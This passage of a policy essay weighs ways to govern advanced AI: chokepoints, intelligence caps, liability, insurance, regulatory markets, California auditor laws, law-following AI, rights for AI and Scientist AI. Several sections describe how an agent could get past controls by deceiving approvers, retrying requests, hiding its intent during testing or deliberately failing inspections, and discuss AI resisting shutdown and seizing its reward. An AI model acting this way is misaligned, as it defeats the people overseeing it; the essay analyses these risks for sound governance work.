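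The simulation gives less support for restricting knowledge. Luuk claims that starting with little knowledge lengthens the search even for a superintelligent agent. But that agent finished sooner in the digital scenario without chokepoints, where it started with 10% of the possible discoveries, than in the two scenarios where it started with 70%. The scenarios also differ in other ways, such as the number of dead ends, so this result doesn't show that ignorance helps. Luuk mentions a more careful comparison in which less initial knowledge did cause delays, but doesn't report the figures.

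Limiting intelligence, which Luuk ranks below the other two measures, causes the longest delays. Reducing the digital agent's intelligence from 0.9 to 0.1 adds about 80 units of time, roughly twice as much as the chokepoints. In the physical domain it adds about nine times as much. Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence delays progress substantially in every scenario, but prefers control for other reasons.

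A more basic limitation is that the simulated chokepoints always hold. Every agent waits for the required time and then continues, and none deceives the person who gives approval, steals a password or looks for another way in. The simulation therefore measures how much a delay slows an agent that complies with it, but doesn't test whether a superintelligent system would comply.

### Ways around a chokepoint

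Luuk concedes that the argument about slow experiments is weakest for software. A system looking for a flaw in a program can try ideas at computing speed, and a financial transfer or a change to a company's cloud servers may take effect before anyone can react. Luuk proposes to "put physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or approval from several people before a critical change. AI research is largely digital, so the argument is also weak for much of self-improvement. Companies also have a commercial reason to give agents broad access and remove approvals that slow them down.

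Some critics argue that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw through which an agent could gain critical authority, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. Luuk accepts that if this were true, limits on control would be futile and only alignment (giving AI the right goals) could keep people safe. But the agent would have to find the flaw, obtain the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before defenders responded. Whether it could do all this depends on how people built that particular system. This is a good answer to the claim that failure is inevitable, but it doesn't show that any existing bank or power grid would withstand such an attack.

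The agent could also manipulate people. Luuk replies that a well-designed institution never lets one person hand over critical control. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of fooling any one official. If three officials must approve separately and their mistakes are independent, its chance of fooling all three is 0.1%. But if the agent could keep submitting new requests, it would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 700 attempts. Institutions would have to limit repeated requests and investigate failed ones. They would also need outside attestations, so that the officials don't all rely on the agent's own account.

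Finally, a superintelligent system might not need experiments. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that such a system could infer much from very little evidence. Luuk points out, however, that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but confirmed it only in 2012. Mathematics is an exception, since a proof needs no experiment, but a theorem has no physical effect until someone builds something with it. If Bostrom is right, restricting knowledge will achieve less and chokepoints will matter more.

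### Limiting intelligence instead

Bostrom thought that people would have to set up any method of controlling what AI can do before a system became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be impossible to constrain. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists his four methods: boxing (confining the system), incentive design (giving it reasons to cooperate), stunting (which includes limiting its intellectual faculties or the information it receives) and tripwires (checks that detect danger and shut the system down).

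Bostrom saw two problems with stunting a system, or limiting its intellect. A stunted system is less useful, and if its developers stunt it severely, some other system will set off the intelligence explosion. A participant in *Superintelligence 13*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, said the difficulty was finding a level at which the AI is useful but can't recursively improve itself. The organiser wrote in the discussion notes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence.

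Luuk uses Bostrom's two objections to argue against limiting intelligence, but they also apply to limiting control and knowledge. A chemist gets less help from a system that can't read certain papers or order any chemicals. If one country restricts what its agents may do, another can deploy agents without restrictions. Limiting knowledge is a form of stunting in Bostrom's sense. The objections therefore show that every limit has drawbacks, but not which limit is best.

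Luuk also argues that if AI improves very quickly, nobody will be able to reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and that if it improves slowly enough for people to intervene, limits on control and knowledge can also work. But a government could limit intelligence in advance, as the compute thresholds in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty try to do. Even if slow progress leaves time for both kinds of limit, that doesn't make limits on control the better choice.

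Luuk's strongest reason is that limiting intelligence doesn't address the KC and C pathways. A mediocre system that controls a chemical plant can kill people by following a bad instruction. Limits on action are therefore necessary whether or not governments also limit intelligence. But they may not be sufficient on their own, especially if the system is far more intelligent than the people who set the limits.

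Limits on control leave much more of AI's form open than a cap on intelligence does, since a cap excludes every design above it. An agent of any design could comply with a rule requiring two approvals before it changes a power grid's settings. Luuk's full proposal is less neutral, because it would have developers remove dangerous information from training data and keep models in an "advisory" mode by default, in which they give advice but don't act. Developers could still build autonomous agents, but would have to gate and log whatever those agents did on their own.

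### Power without superintelligence

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want to control what AI can do. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Luuk supposes superintelligence could exist and argues that limits could contain it, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

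Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because of better knowledge and tools. People will also use AI as a tool, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to be meaningfully more capable than people working with it. They predict, for example, that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

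In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, loss of control would happen in two steps. AI systems would have to gain power by becoming more capable, and then use it against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

They suggest methods that engineers already use, such as circuit breakers, which stop a process when it crosses a safety threshold, and least privilege, which gives each system only the access it needs. They also want most defences to be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can look for suspicious patterns across many messages. The filter works the same way whether a person or any kind of AI wrote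 them.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders can use AI too, for example to find and repair flaws before attackers discover them. This helps most if the defenders' systems are about as capable as the attackers', so a bank whose best AI is years behind the one attacking it could rely on this defense much less.

The prediction about persuasion also wouldn't show whether chokepoints are safe from manipulation. An official who approves a payment on false evidence doesn't know that it goes against anyone's interests. The agent only has to deceive the official, which may be much easier than talking someone into harming themselves.

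### Replies to the normal view

The AI Futures Project, a team known for expecting rapid progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. The resulting systems would be so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about what AI can't do would be irrelevant. If this is right, it undermines their prediction that AI will remain comparable to people with good tools. It weakens Luuk's argument less, because that argument already allows for superintelligence.

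*AI is Not Normal Technology* says it is deeply mistaken to think that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs, but grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. For example, slowing down AI could weaken defences while adversaries improve their attacks. People can therefore support controls on what AI does without agreeing about how powerful it will become.

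*Precedents for the Unprecedented* challenges the assumption that people can separate intelligence from control. It argues from history that when a much smarter and better organised agent enters a domain, it usually reshapes it to suit itself. Better planning, persuasion and coordination give the agent control of resources and institutions, and formal checks stop constraining it in practice. The comparison with AI is imperfect because conquerors usually arrived with their own ships, weapons and money. An AI system starts with the access its operators give it, though they may keep giving it more.

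Anthony Aguirre's paper "Control Inversion", summarised by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*, argues that a tool gives power to its user, but that increasingly intelligent, general and autonomous AI will absorb power instead. An AI could do this without breaking into anything. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "power" for things, such as money, that help many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. An agent that invests well will make money, so its owners will probably give it more to manage, and their competitors will feel pressure to do the same. Every trade could be legal and every new permission properly approved, leaving a chokepoint that examines one action at a time with nothing to reject.

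Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be cautious, and argue that a system will have to prove itself on less important decisions long before it makes consequential ones. That process should catch a system that misunderstands instructions. It works less well against one that behaves well only during testing, because good behaviour would earn it more access. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it. If detection doesn't improve as fast as deception, extending trust gradually will still give control to deceptive systems.

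### Limits as developers build them

In 2026, several developers' agents reached real systems during tests. These incidents are some of the most direct evidence so far on whether limits hold in practice, and they are discouraging. The agents were not superintelligent, so limits can fail well before AI reaches that level. Leading developers know their own agents better than almost anyone, so a water company that connects an agent to its pumps probably won't build better barriers than they did.

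The incidents show why a regulator shouldn't accept a diagram of a chokepoint as evidence that it works. They also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that market forces will be the main means of keeping AI under control, although the two also want regulation to help. But the incidents don't prove that all limits will fail. Confining an agent during a test is different from requiring a physical key and two independent approvals before it can act on critical infrastructure.

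Luuk asks researchers to test the model's predictions about chokepoints on real agents. Regulators could go further and have capable agents attack a copy of each critical chokepoint before anyone relies on it. A barrier that stops today's best agents may not stop their successors, so inspectors would have to repeat the attack with each new generation before giving it access to the real system. An agent intelligent enough to recognise the test could deliberately fail and wait for access to the real system.

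## Can liability for harm replace rules about design?

Liability lets developers build what they like and pay only if somebody is hurt, so it restricts an AI's form less than any other kind of rule. It also doesn't require anyone to predict what an AI will do, as inspectors must before an agent gets access to a power grid.

Liability also affects what developers do beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of a bill on certifying AI, describes liability as both compensating injured people and encouraging everyone else to take care.

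The type of liability determines how much a developer's care matters. Under negligence, California's general rule for injuries, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was.

### What a precaution is worth

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots on city pavements. Without extra precautions, they injure 40 people a year, and each injury costs the company $50,000 in damages. The company could slow the robots down, fit better sensors, do both, or replace the navigation software with a new design.

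| Precaution | Cost per year | Injuries per year | Damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 40 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Slower robots | $0.3 million | 25 | $1.25 million | $1.55 million |
| Better sensors | $0.6 million | 20 | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| Slower robots and better sensors | $0.9 million | 12 | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |
| New software | $1.5 million | 4 | $0.2 million | $1.7 million |

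Under strict liability, the company slows the robots and fits the sensors because that option has the lowest total. It rejects the new software, which would cost another $600,000 and save only $400,000 in damages. If engineers then cut the software's cost to $1.2 million, its total would fall to $1.4 million and the company would switch without any change in the law. Under a design rule that required better sensors, the company would have to keep buying them even if the new software made them useless.

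A negligence rule leads to the same choice if the courts work out the same figures. A company that took both precautions would count as reasonably careful, so it would owe nothing for the remaining 12 injuries and the victims would bear that $600,000. But to decide what was reasonable, the court has to examine the design. Courts often compare a defendant with the rest of its industry, which is difficult if nobody else builds that kind of AI.

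Victims may also struggle to show what the developer should have done differently, because AI systems often behave in ways their designers did not intend and could not easily predict (Hadfield and Clark, *Regulatory Markets*, 2023). Strict liability avoids this question and is more neutral than negligence, although the victim still has to show that the system caused the injury.

### Harm that nobody pays for

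Liability works less well when the harm is larger than the company's assets. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a model with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. It would save money on average by refusing a precaution that cost $50 million a year and removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent 20 times its cost in expected damage.

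Some harm is also hard to trace. If victims can identify the responsible company in only one case in ten, the company pays for a tenth of the harm it does. Courts could correct this by awarding ten times the damage in the cases they hear. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to apply strict liability and punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to advanced AI. But multiplying the damages doesn't help if no victim can trace the harm, as when an anonymous criminal uses a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Signed records of what agents do, like the hub's log in Salfeld-Nebgen's model, would make more cases traceable.

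The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer no reason to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. Courts could charge for part of this risk in advance. If an agent escaped from its developer's computers and did $1 million of damage, the court could add punitive damages for the far greater harm that the same fault might have caused. However, this works only if a small accident happens before the large one, and the judge or jury would have to put a price on a disaster that never occurred.

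### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require AI developers to carry insurance, as many already require of drivers. A developer would then pay for its risk every year, whether or not an accident happened, and the insurer could pay claims that the developer couldn't.

If the $10 billion company had to buy $50 billion of cover, a fair premium for a one in 1,000 risk would be about $50 million a year. The company would also have a $10 million expected loss of its own assets, so the risk would cost it $60 million a year in total. The $50 million precaution would now be worth buying, provided the insurer noticed it and reduced the premium. But if the precaution cost $100 million, the company would still refuse it, because other people would bear $940 million of the expected damage.

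Insurers might not want to sell that much cover. They normally combine many risks that are unlikely to occur together, but one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. They also base premiums on past claims, and no AI system has yet caused a trillion-dollar accident.

Insurers would probably impose design rules too. An insurer that charged every developer the same would attract the careless ones, so insurers would have to ask how each system works. Fire insurers often charge less for a building with sprinklers, and an AI insurer might do the same for a system with an off switch or readable logs. It would probably charge more for an unfamiliar architecture just because there were no past claims to study. A developer could try another insurer, but if every insurer refused to cover the system, compulsory insurance would in effect ban it without any legislature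 having voted to do so.

Liability and insurance could replace many design rules for products like the delivery robots, whose accidents are common enough to count and small enough to pay for. For catastrophic risks, they can only supplement rules that apply before harm occurs.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark want private bodies to choose safety methods too, but these bodies would answer to the government for the results. Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University and Clark is at Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate.

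They see two problems with existing approaches. Legislatures struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements. If they leave the task to industry, companies and standards bodies end up making political choices, such as what counts as discrimination. A regulatory market would separate the goals from the methods. For self-driving cars, it would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate.
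2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every car company must buy the services of one of these regulators but can choose which, and can switch later.
4. The private regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations. It might search the cars' data for risky driving, or even modify their algorithms.
5. The government tracks the accident rates under each regulator and can suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that falls short.

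The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They aren't supposed to compete on leniency, because each has to achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence.

The government doesn't have to say how a car should drive itself, but a private regulator may. In Hadfield and Clark's banking example, a regulator could tell banks which techniques to use to protect customers' data, or let them propose their own and test the results. A company with an unusual design would need only one regulator willing to accept it. However, few companies build the most advanced models, so there may not be enough customers to support several regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would have to make sure the market was large enough for real competition.

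The results also have to be measurable. Car accidents are frequent enough for officials to notice a bad regulator within a year or two, but attacks with biological weapons are too rare for that. Hadfield and Clark suggest that an expert group license companies that test AI models, based on whether their testing "warrants high confidence" that a model won't help terrorists make such weapons. The experts would have to assess the testing methods, because they couldn't count the attacks that testing had prevented. A regulator could therefore use an ineffective method for years without losing its licence. Regulatory markets are better than liability at dealing with catastrophes only because they require somebody to look for the danger before it causes harm.

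### Two California laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on private AI auditors, Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405). Neither law requires an AI developer to have an audit, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The article quotes AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework".

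SB 813 initially gave developers a strong incentive to seek certification. Under the March 2025 version, a company whose AI was certified by an approved private body would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless its misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that immunity discourages care. The robot company, for example, would have owed nothing for its accidents once it had a certificate, so it would have had no financial reason to take precautions the certifier didn't check. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

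The final version drops this defence. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court could treat the audit as evidence that the developer took care, but the victim could still win.

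AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids anyone to sell or carry out certain AI audits after 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. These are audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own work or assign an employee to an audit if, within the past 12 months, that employee had an important role at the audited company in whatever the audit examines.

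| | Regulatory markets | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the government set a safety outcome? | Yes | No | No |
| Must developers hire a private body? | Yes | No | No |
| Who chooses the methods? | The private regulator | The auditor proposes them when applying for recognition | The auditor, following recognised industry standards where they exist |
| Does the private body need state approval? | Yes, a licence | Only to become a recognised verifier | Yes, registration |

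The laws therefore create a supply of private inspectors but leave out the two most important parts of Hadfield and Clark's model, a required outcome and a duty to buy the inspectors' services. They also do little to tie an auditor's status to results. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general withdraw a certifier's approval if AI it had certified caused significant harm. The final version directs the agency to consider problems such as conflicts of interest and poor records, but doesn't mention harm caused by AI the auditor approved.

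Neither law names an AI design. But AB 1405 relies on recognised standards, which could favour familiar systems because industry usually writes standards for technology it already uses. An auditor could examine a new kind of AI without recognised standards, but a court might find that audit less convincing.

California may soon go further. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an executive order of 18 September brought several of the deadlines forward to 2027. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside leading AI companies and on a government-verified "kill switch" for advanced models. Placing verifiers inside companies would increase outside scrutiny without favouring any design, but a compulsory kill switch would be a design rule.

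### Agents that obey the law

All these rules put legal duties on people and companies. Salib and Goldstein argue that this will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight, so the law will have to govern the systems directly. One proposal would do this by changing what the systems are like, and another by changing what they stand to gain.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse, for example, to collect a debt by breaking into the debtor's email account. They worry that agents that can do computer work as well as human experts could also commit the crimes that experts commit. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says their main innovation is to give agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

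O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call law-following AI a "plausibly desirable form of AI technology" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Unlike liability, requiring AI to follow the law could prevent a disaster that would leave nobody to sue. However, this requirement is itself a rule about design. Developers could choose any architecture and give an agent many different goals, but the agent would have to put obeying the law above those goals.

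The most serious objection is that a requirement that developers make an agent obey the law may be unnecessary or impossible to meet. If they could do this reliably, they could presumably make the agent follow better rules instead. If they couldn't, the requirement wouldn't make the agent safe.

An agent under perfect control does whatever its owner wants, and its owner may want to commit a crime. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, are especially concerned about governments. They argue that before an agent is given government power, it is essential to verify that it will obey the law even when instructed not to. A perfectly obedient machine would falsify an election result if told to, an order that a human official could refuse. This is a good reason to want law-following agents, though it doesn't show that developers can build them. O'Keefe and colleagues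 call their account only a first step.

Not every law suits a machine, either. Discussing O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1*, a critic questioned whether laws were the right thing to encode. O'Keefe replied that agents need only follow "some defined set" of human rules, since following every law would be hard and unnecessary. Somebody would have to choose that set, which raises the same difficulties as choosing red lines. An agent that obeyed the rules but cared more about something else would also have a reason to persuade people to change those rules.

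### Property and contracts for AI

Salib and Goldstein discuss AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals that conflict with ours. They propose letting these systems make contracts, own property and sue for certain injuries, which are private-law rights that corporations already have. Their argument is based on human safety and doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious.

Under current law, a company owns its AI and can switch it off or reprogram it. The company has a reason to do so even if the AI's goals are only partly wrong, because a replacement that shared more of the company's goals would be more valuable. Either action would prevent the AI from achieving its present goals, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to try harder to stop it. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever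 the other does, although both would prefer peace to conflict.

They argue that threatening the AI with punishment won't help much, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off wouldn't be enough either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and the right would benefit the AI only at people's expense.

Trade can benefit both people and AIs. People might offer an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for cancer. Contract rights would let either side enforce the deal, and property rights would stop the AI company from taking the computing power back. Salib and Goldstein rely on billions of ordinary deals like this to make peace too valuable to give up, because nobody would be left to enforce a single contract not to destroy each other.

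The table illustrates how this changes the incentives, using made-up payoffs for one side. The other side faces the same choices.

| One side's choice | Payoff if the other side is peaceful | Payoff if the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Peace without trade | 5 | 0 |
| Peace with trade | 15 | 0 |
| Attack | 7 | 2 |

Without trade, attacking has the higher payoff whatever the other side does. With trade, peace yields 15 instead of 7 if the other side is also peaceful. But attacking is still better against an attacker, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. With these numbers, each side should choose peace if it thinks the other has a more than 20% chance of doing so too.

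Private-law rights would also extend liability to the AI itself. A court could fine an AI only if it had something to lose, such as money or computing power, so Salib and Goldstein consider the rights necessary for imposing legal duties directly on AI. The incentives would apply to systems with very different architectures and goals, because most goals are easier to achieve with more resources. They wouldn't restrain an AI whose goal was incompatible with human survival, or one that didn't plan far enough ahead to care about future trade.

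The hardest objection is that people might have little to sell. If AI could do everything better and more cheaply, trade with people might add only 1 point to the value of peace instead of 10. Peace would then be worth 6 and attacking 7, so the prisoner's dilemma would return.

Salib and Goldstein reply that people may remain better than AI at some tasks, and that trade can continue through comparative advantage even if AI becomes better at all of them. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, while a person will inspect a building for $30 an hour. The AI should hire the person even if it could inspect the building faster, because each hour away from drug design would cost it $1,000.

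This reply depends on the AI's time being scarce. If the AI could run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it could inspect the building without doing less drug design, and the person would have to accept less than $5 an hour to compete. A shortage of chips might keep copies expensive for a while. Salib and Goldstein claim only that mutually beneficial trade may remain possible "for much longer than many expect". If that trade does end, AI systems that have spent years earning and saving could by then control far more resources than when people first gave them rights, and would be much harder to defeat.

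## Does safety require a particular kind of AI?

Governments that rely on liability, trade or chokepoints let developers build AI systems with their own goals and then try to manage what those systems do. Some researchers think a capable enough agent will eventually defeat any limit people place on it. If they are right, governments have to decide which kinds of AI system anyone may build.

A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more money, computing power and access, so a system that pursues goals will tend to seek these things. An off switch or a permission check is then an obstacle, and if the system plans much better than the people who maintain the check, it will probably find a way past it. Luuk argues for restricting control on the grounds that the system would also need time, knowledge and access to do so. These requirements may delay an escape,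 but the system would still have a reason to keep looking for one.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to how developers train AI. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, so they may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for good results, but the reward only approximates what people want. The best way for a sufficiently capable system to maximise its reward is to seize control of the mechanism that provides it and stop anyone from interfering.

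Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle because a catastrophe could be extremely harmful and its probability is unknown. Even if their argument justifies forbidding one kind of AI, it doesn't justify requiring everyone to build another kind.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) identifies the dangerous kind of AI by three properties. Of the systems in the table, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and GPT-4 and o3 are OpenAI models from 2023 and 2025.

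| Property | A system is strong in it if it | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Carries out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or could easily be made to | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Does many kinds of task, including some it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4 | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
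| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

Full artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre argues that this combination makes people so effective, and that AGI would let companies replace them entirely.

Aguirre also thinks that a superhuman system of this kind would be uncontrollable by nature, because nobody can control something they can neither understand nor predict. That claim is too broad, since a rider can control a horse without predicting everything it will do. But the rider can plan further ahead than the horse, whereas a superintelligent system could plan further ahead than us. Aguirre expects serious harm even if developers make AI do what people want, because a few companies could then use it to run most of the economy, leaving everyone else with little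 power.

### Caps, tiers and liability

Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training, a thousand times the upper threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A second cap, of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, would stop AI from operating too quickly. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so one system could run on up to roughly 100,000 of them under the second cap.

Developers would have to count all the computing that shaped a model. If a company trained a small model on the output of a large one, the small model's total would include the large model's training. Someone who used only 10²⁴ FLOP to copy the skills of a 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP model would exceed the cap. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep running.

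In the essay's chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre calls the caps "relatively agnostic" about how people develop software. He also concedes that they are a blunt tool, because a system below them could still cause serious disruption. The proposal therefore adds licensing tiers:

| Risk tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
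| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that risk stays within limits, plus a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
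| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre's essay calls for closing the gates to AGI, but its RT-3 tier would let a developer build such a system after guaranteeing that it was safe. Nobody knows how to do that today, so the tier would work as a ban until somebody found a way. Countries could also agree to raise the compute caps if that became safe.

Writing and passing such rules would take time, so Aguirre wants liability to come first. Developing or operating a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent would legally count as "abnormally dangerous". Liability would be strict, and also joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges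 could order a company to stop work that endangered the public.

Companies could return to ordinary, fault-based liability through a safe harbour if they showed that their system was weak, narrow, passive (hardly able to act without a person), or guaranteed to be safe and controllable. Another safe harbour would cover any system that used at most a tenth of the compute each cap allows. That leaves a gap, because an efficient agent trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could be highly capable, general and autonomous and still avoid strict liability. It would need a licence under RT-3, but only once the licensing law existed.

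### Three systems under the scheme

Suppose a drug company uses three systems. One predicts the shapes of proteins. Another answers questions at an expert level in most fields but can't use tools. The company makes the third by giving the question-answering model a browser, an account with a laboratory and a standing instruction to find new antibiotics. Training the question-answering model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below the cap but above the limit for the compute safe harbour.

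| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 | Fault-based |
| Question-answering model | Weak | Strong | Strong | RT-2 | Fault-based |
| Same model with tools and an instruction | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 | Strict |

The two general systems have the same weights, and an engineer might need only an afternoon to connect the question-answering model to the browser and the laboratory account. Aguirre's definition counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. If the conversion is that easy, the question-answering model belongs in RT-3 even while it only answers questions. To keep it in RT-2, the developer would have to make the conversion hard, for example by keeping the weights private and controlling what customers connect to the model.

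### Tool AI

Aguirre uses the term Tool AI for systems that remain under human control because they lack at least one of the three properties. Such systems can still be dangerous. In *Engineering the future*, another chapter of the essay, he compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

Developers could also combine tools into something more capable. One model might suggest molecules, an ordinary program might discard the toxic ones, and a language model might summarise the rest for a chemist to choose from. No single part would be close to AGI, and people could follow what passed between the parts.

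For Aguirre, human control requires that people make the important decisions and that any autonomy come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. Aguirre accepts that this might take "quite different AI architectures" from today's, so even a rule that required only guarantees could favour some designs.

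### A predictor without goals

In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose a more specific design called Scientist AI. One part would develop theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, the non-profit developing the design. LawZero describes agency as a combination of what a system can do, how far it pursues goals and how intelligent it is. Aguirre would cap intelligence, but LawZero wants to keep increasing it while limiting the other two.

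Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how the system would work:

1. A program relabels the training text. It records most sources as claims that somebody made, and reserves plain statements of fact for measurements, calculations, proofs and hypotheses.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. To account for a claim, it has to consider whether the claim is true and why else someone might have made it.
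3. For difficult questions, an Explainer suggests possible explanations. The Predictor judges how likely each one is and what would follow from it, then averages the results.
4. Before releasing an answer, separate code asks the Predictor whether doing so would make a specified harm more likely. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the code withholds the answer.

A model that imitates old cigarette advertisements might write that smoking soothes the throat. Because of the relabelling, the Predictor would instead learn that advertisers made this claim, and one good explanation is that they wanted to sell cigarettes.

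Suppose a clinic asks whether a shipment of vaccine has spoiled. The Explainer generates the hypothesis that the refrigerator failed, and the Predictor gives this a 20% chance. It estimates a 90% chance of spoilage if the refrigerator failed and 5% if it didn't. The averaged answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, or 22%. If the Predictor's direct answer were 40%, it would contradict these estimates, and training penalises such contradictions.

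The most important condition is that training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. Developers therefore couldn't choose between versions by their accuracy after release, because some forecasts come true only when people believe them. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. Choosing the most accurate version could favour one that steers events.

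Bengio and colleagues want to "train the AI within the box", so that it never develops preferences and has no reason to get out. This is a direct reply to the argument that outside limits fail. Earlier research on "oracle" AI was about how to contain a superintelligence once it had been built.

### How strong is the safety argument?

Bengio and colleagues support the design with an inequality:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

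They group Predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, and very few patterns of error do. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences. But nobody has measured either number, and the inequality follows almost directly from how they define R and C. R would be especially hard to measure because almost every network with random weights predicts badly, so researchers can't sample enough good ones to see what share are dangerous.

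The argument also covers only hidden goals that arise within the Predictor, not misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of it. Bengio and colleagues have not finished a method for relabelling the training text, and they acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to confirm from a system's answers that its training ignored consequences. A regulator who relied on this property would therefore have to inspect how the developer trained the system.

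### What existed by late 2026

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed the original proposal, a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing models, but no test of a complete Scientist AI. In the experiment, researchers disturbed the internal calculations of several open models at one sentence of a text, and the models could easily identify the sentence. This matters for safety because developers sometimes use similar disturbances during training, and a model that recognised them might behave differently outside training.

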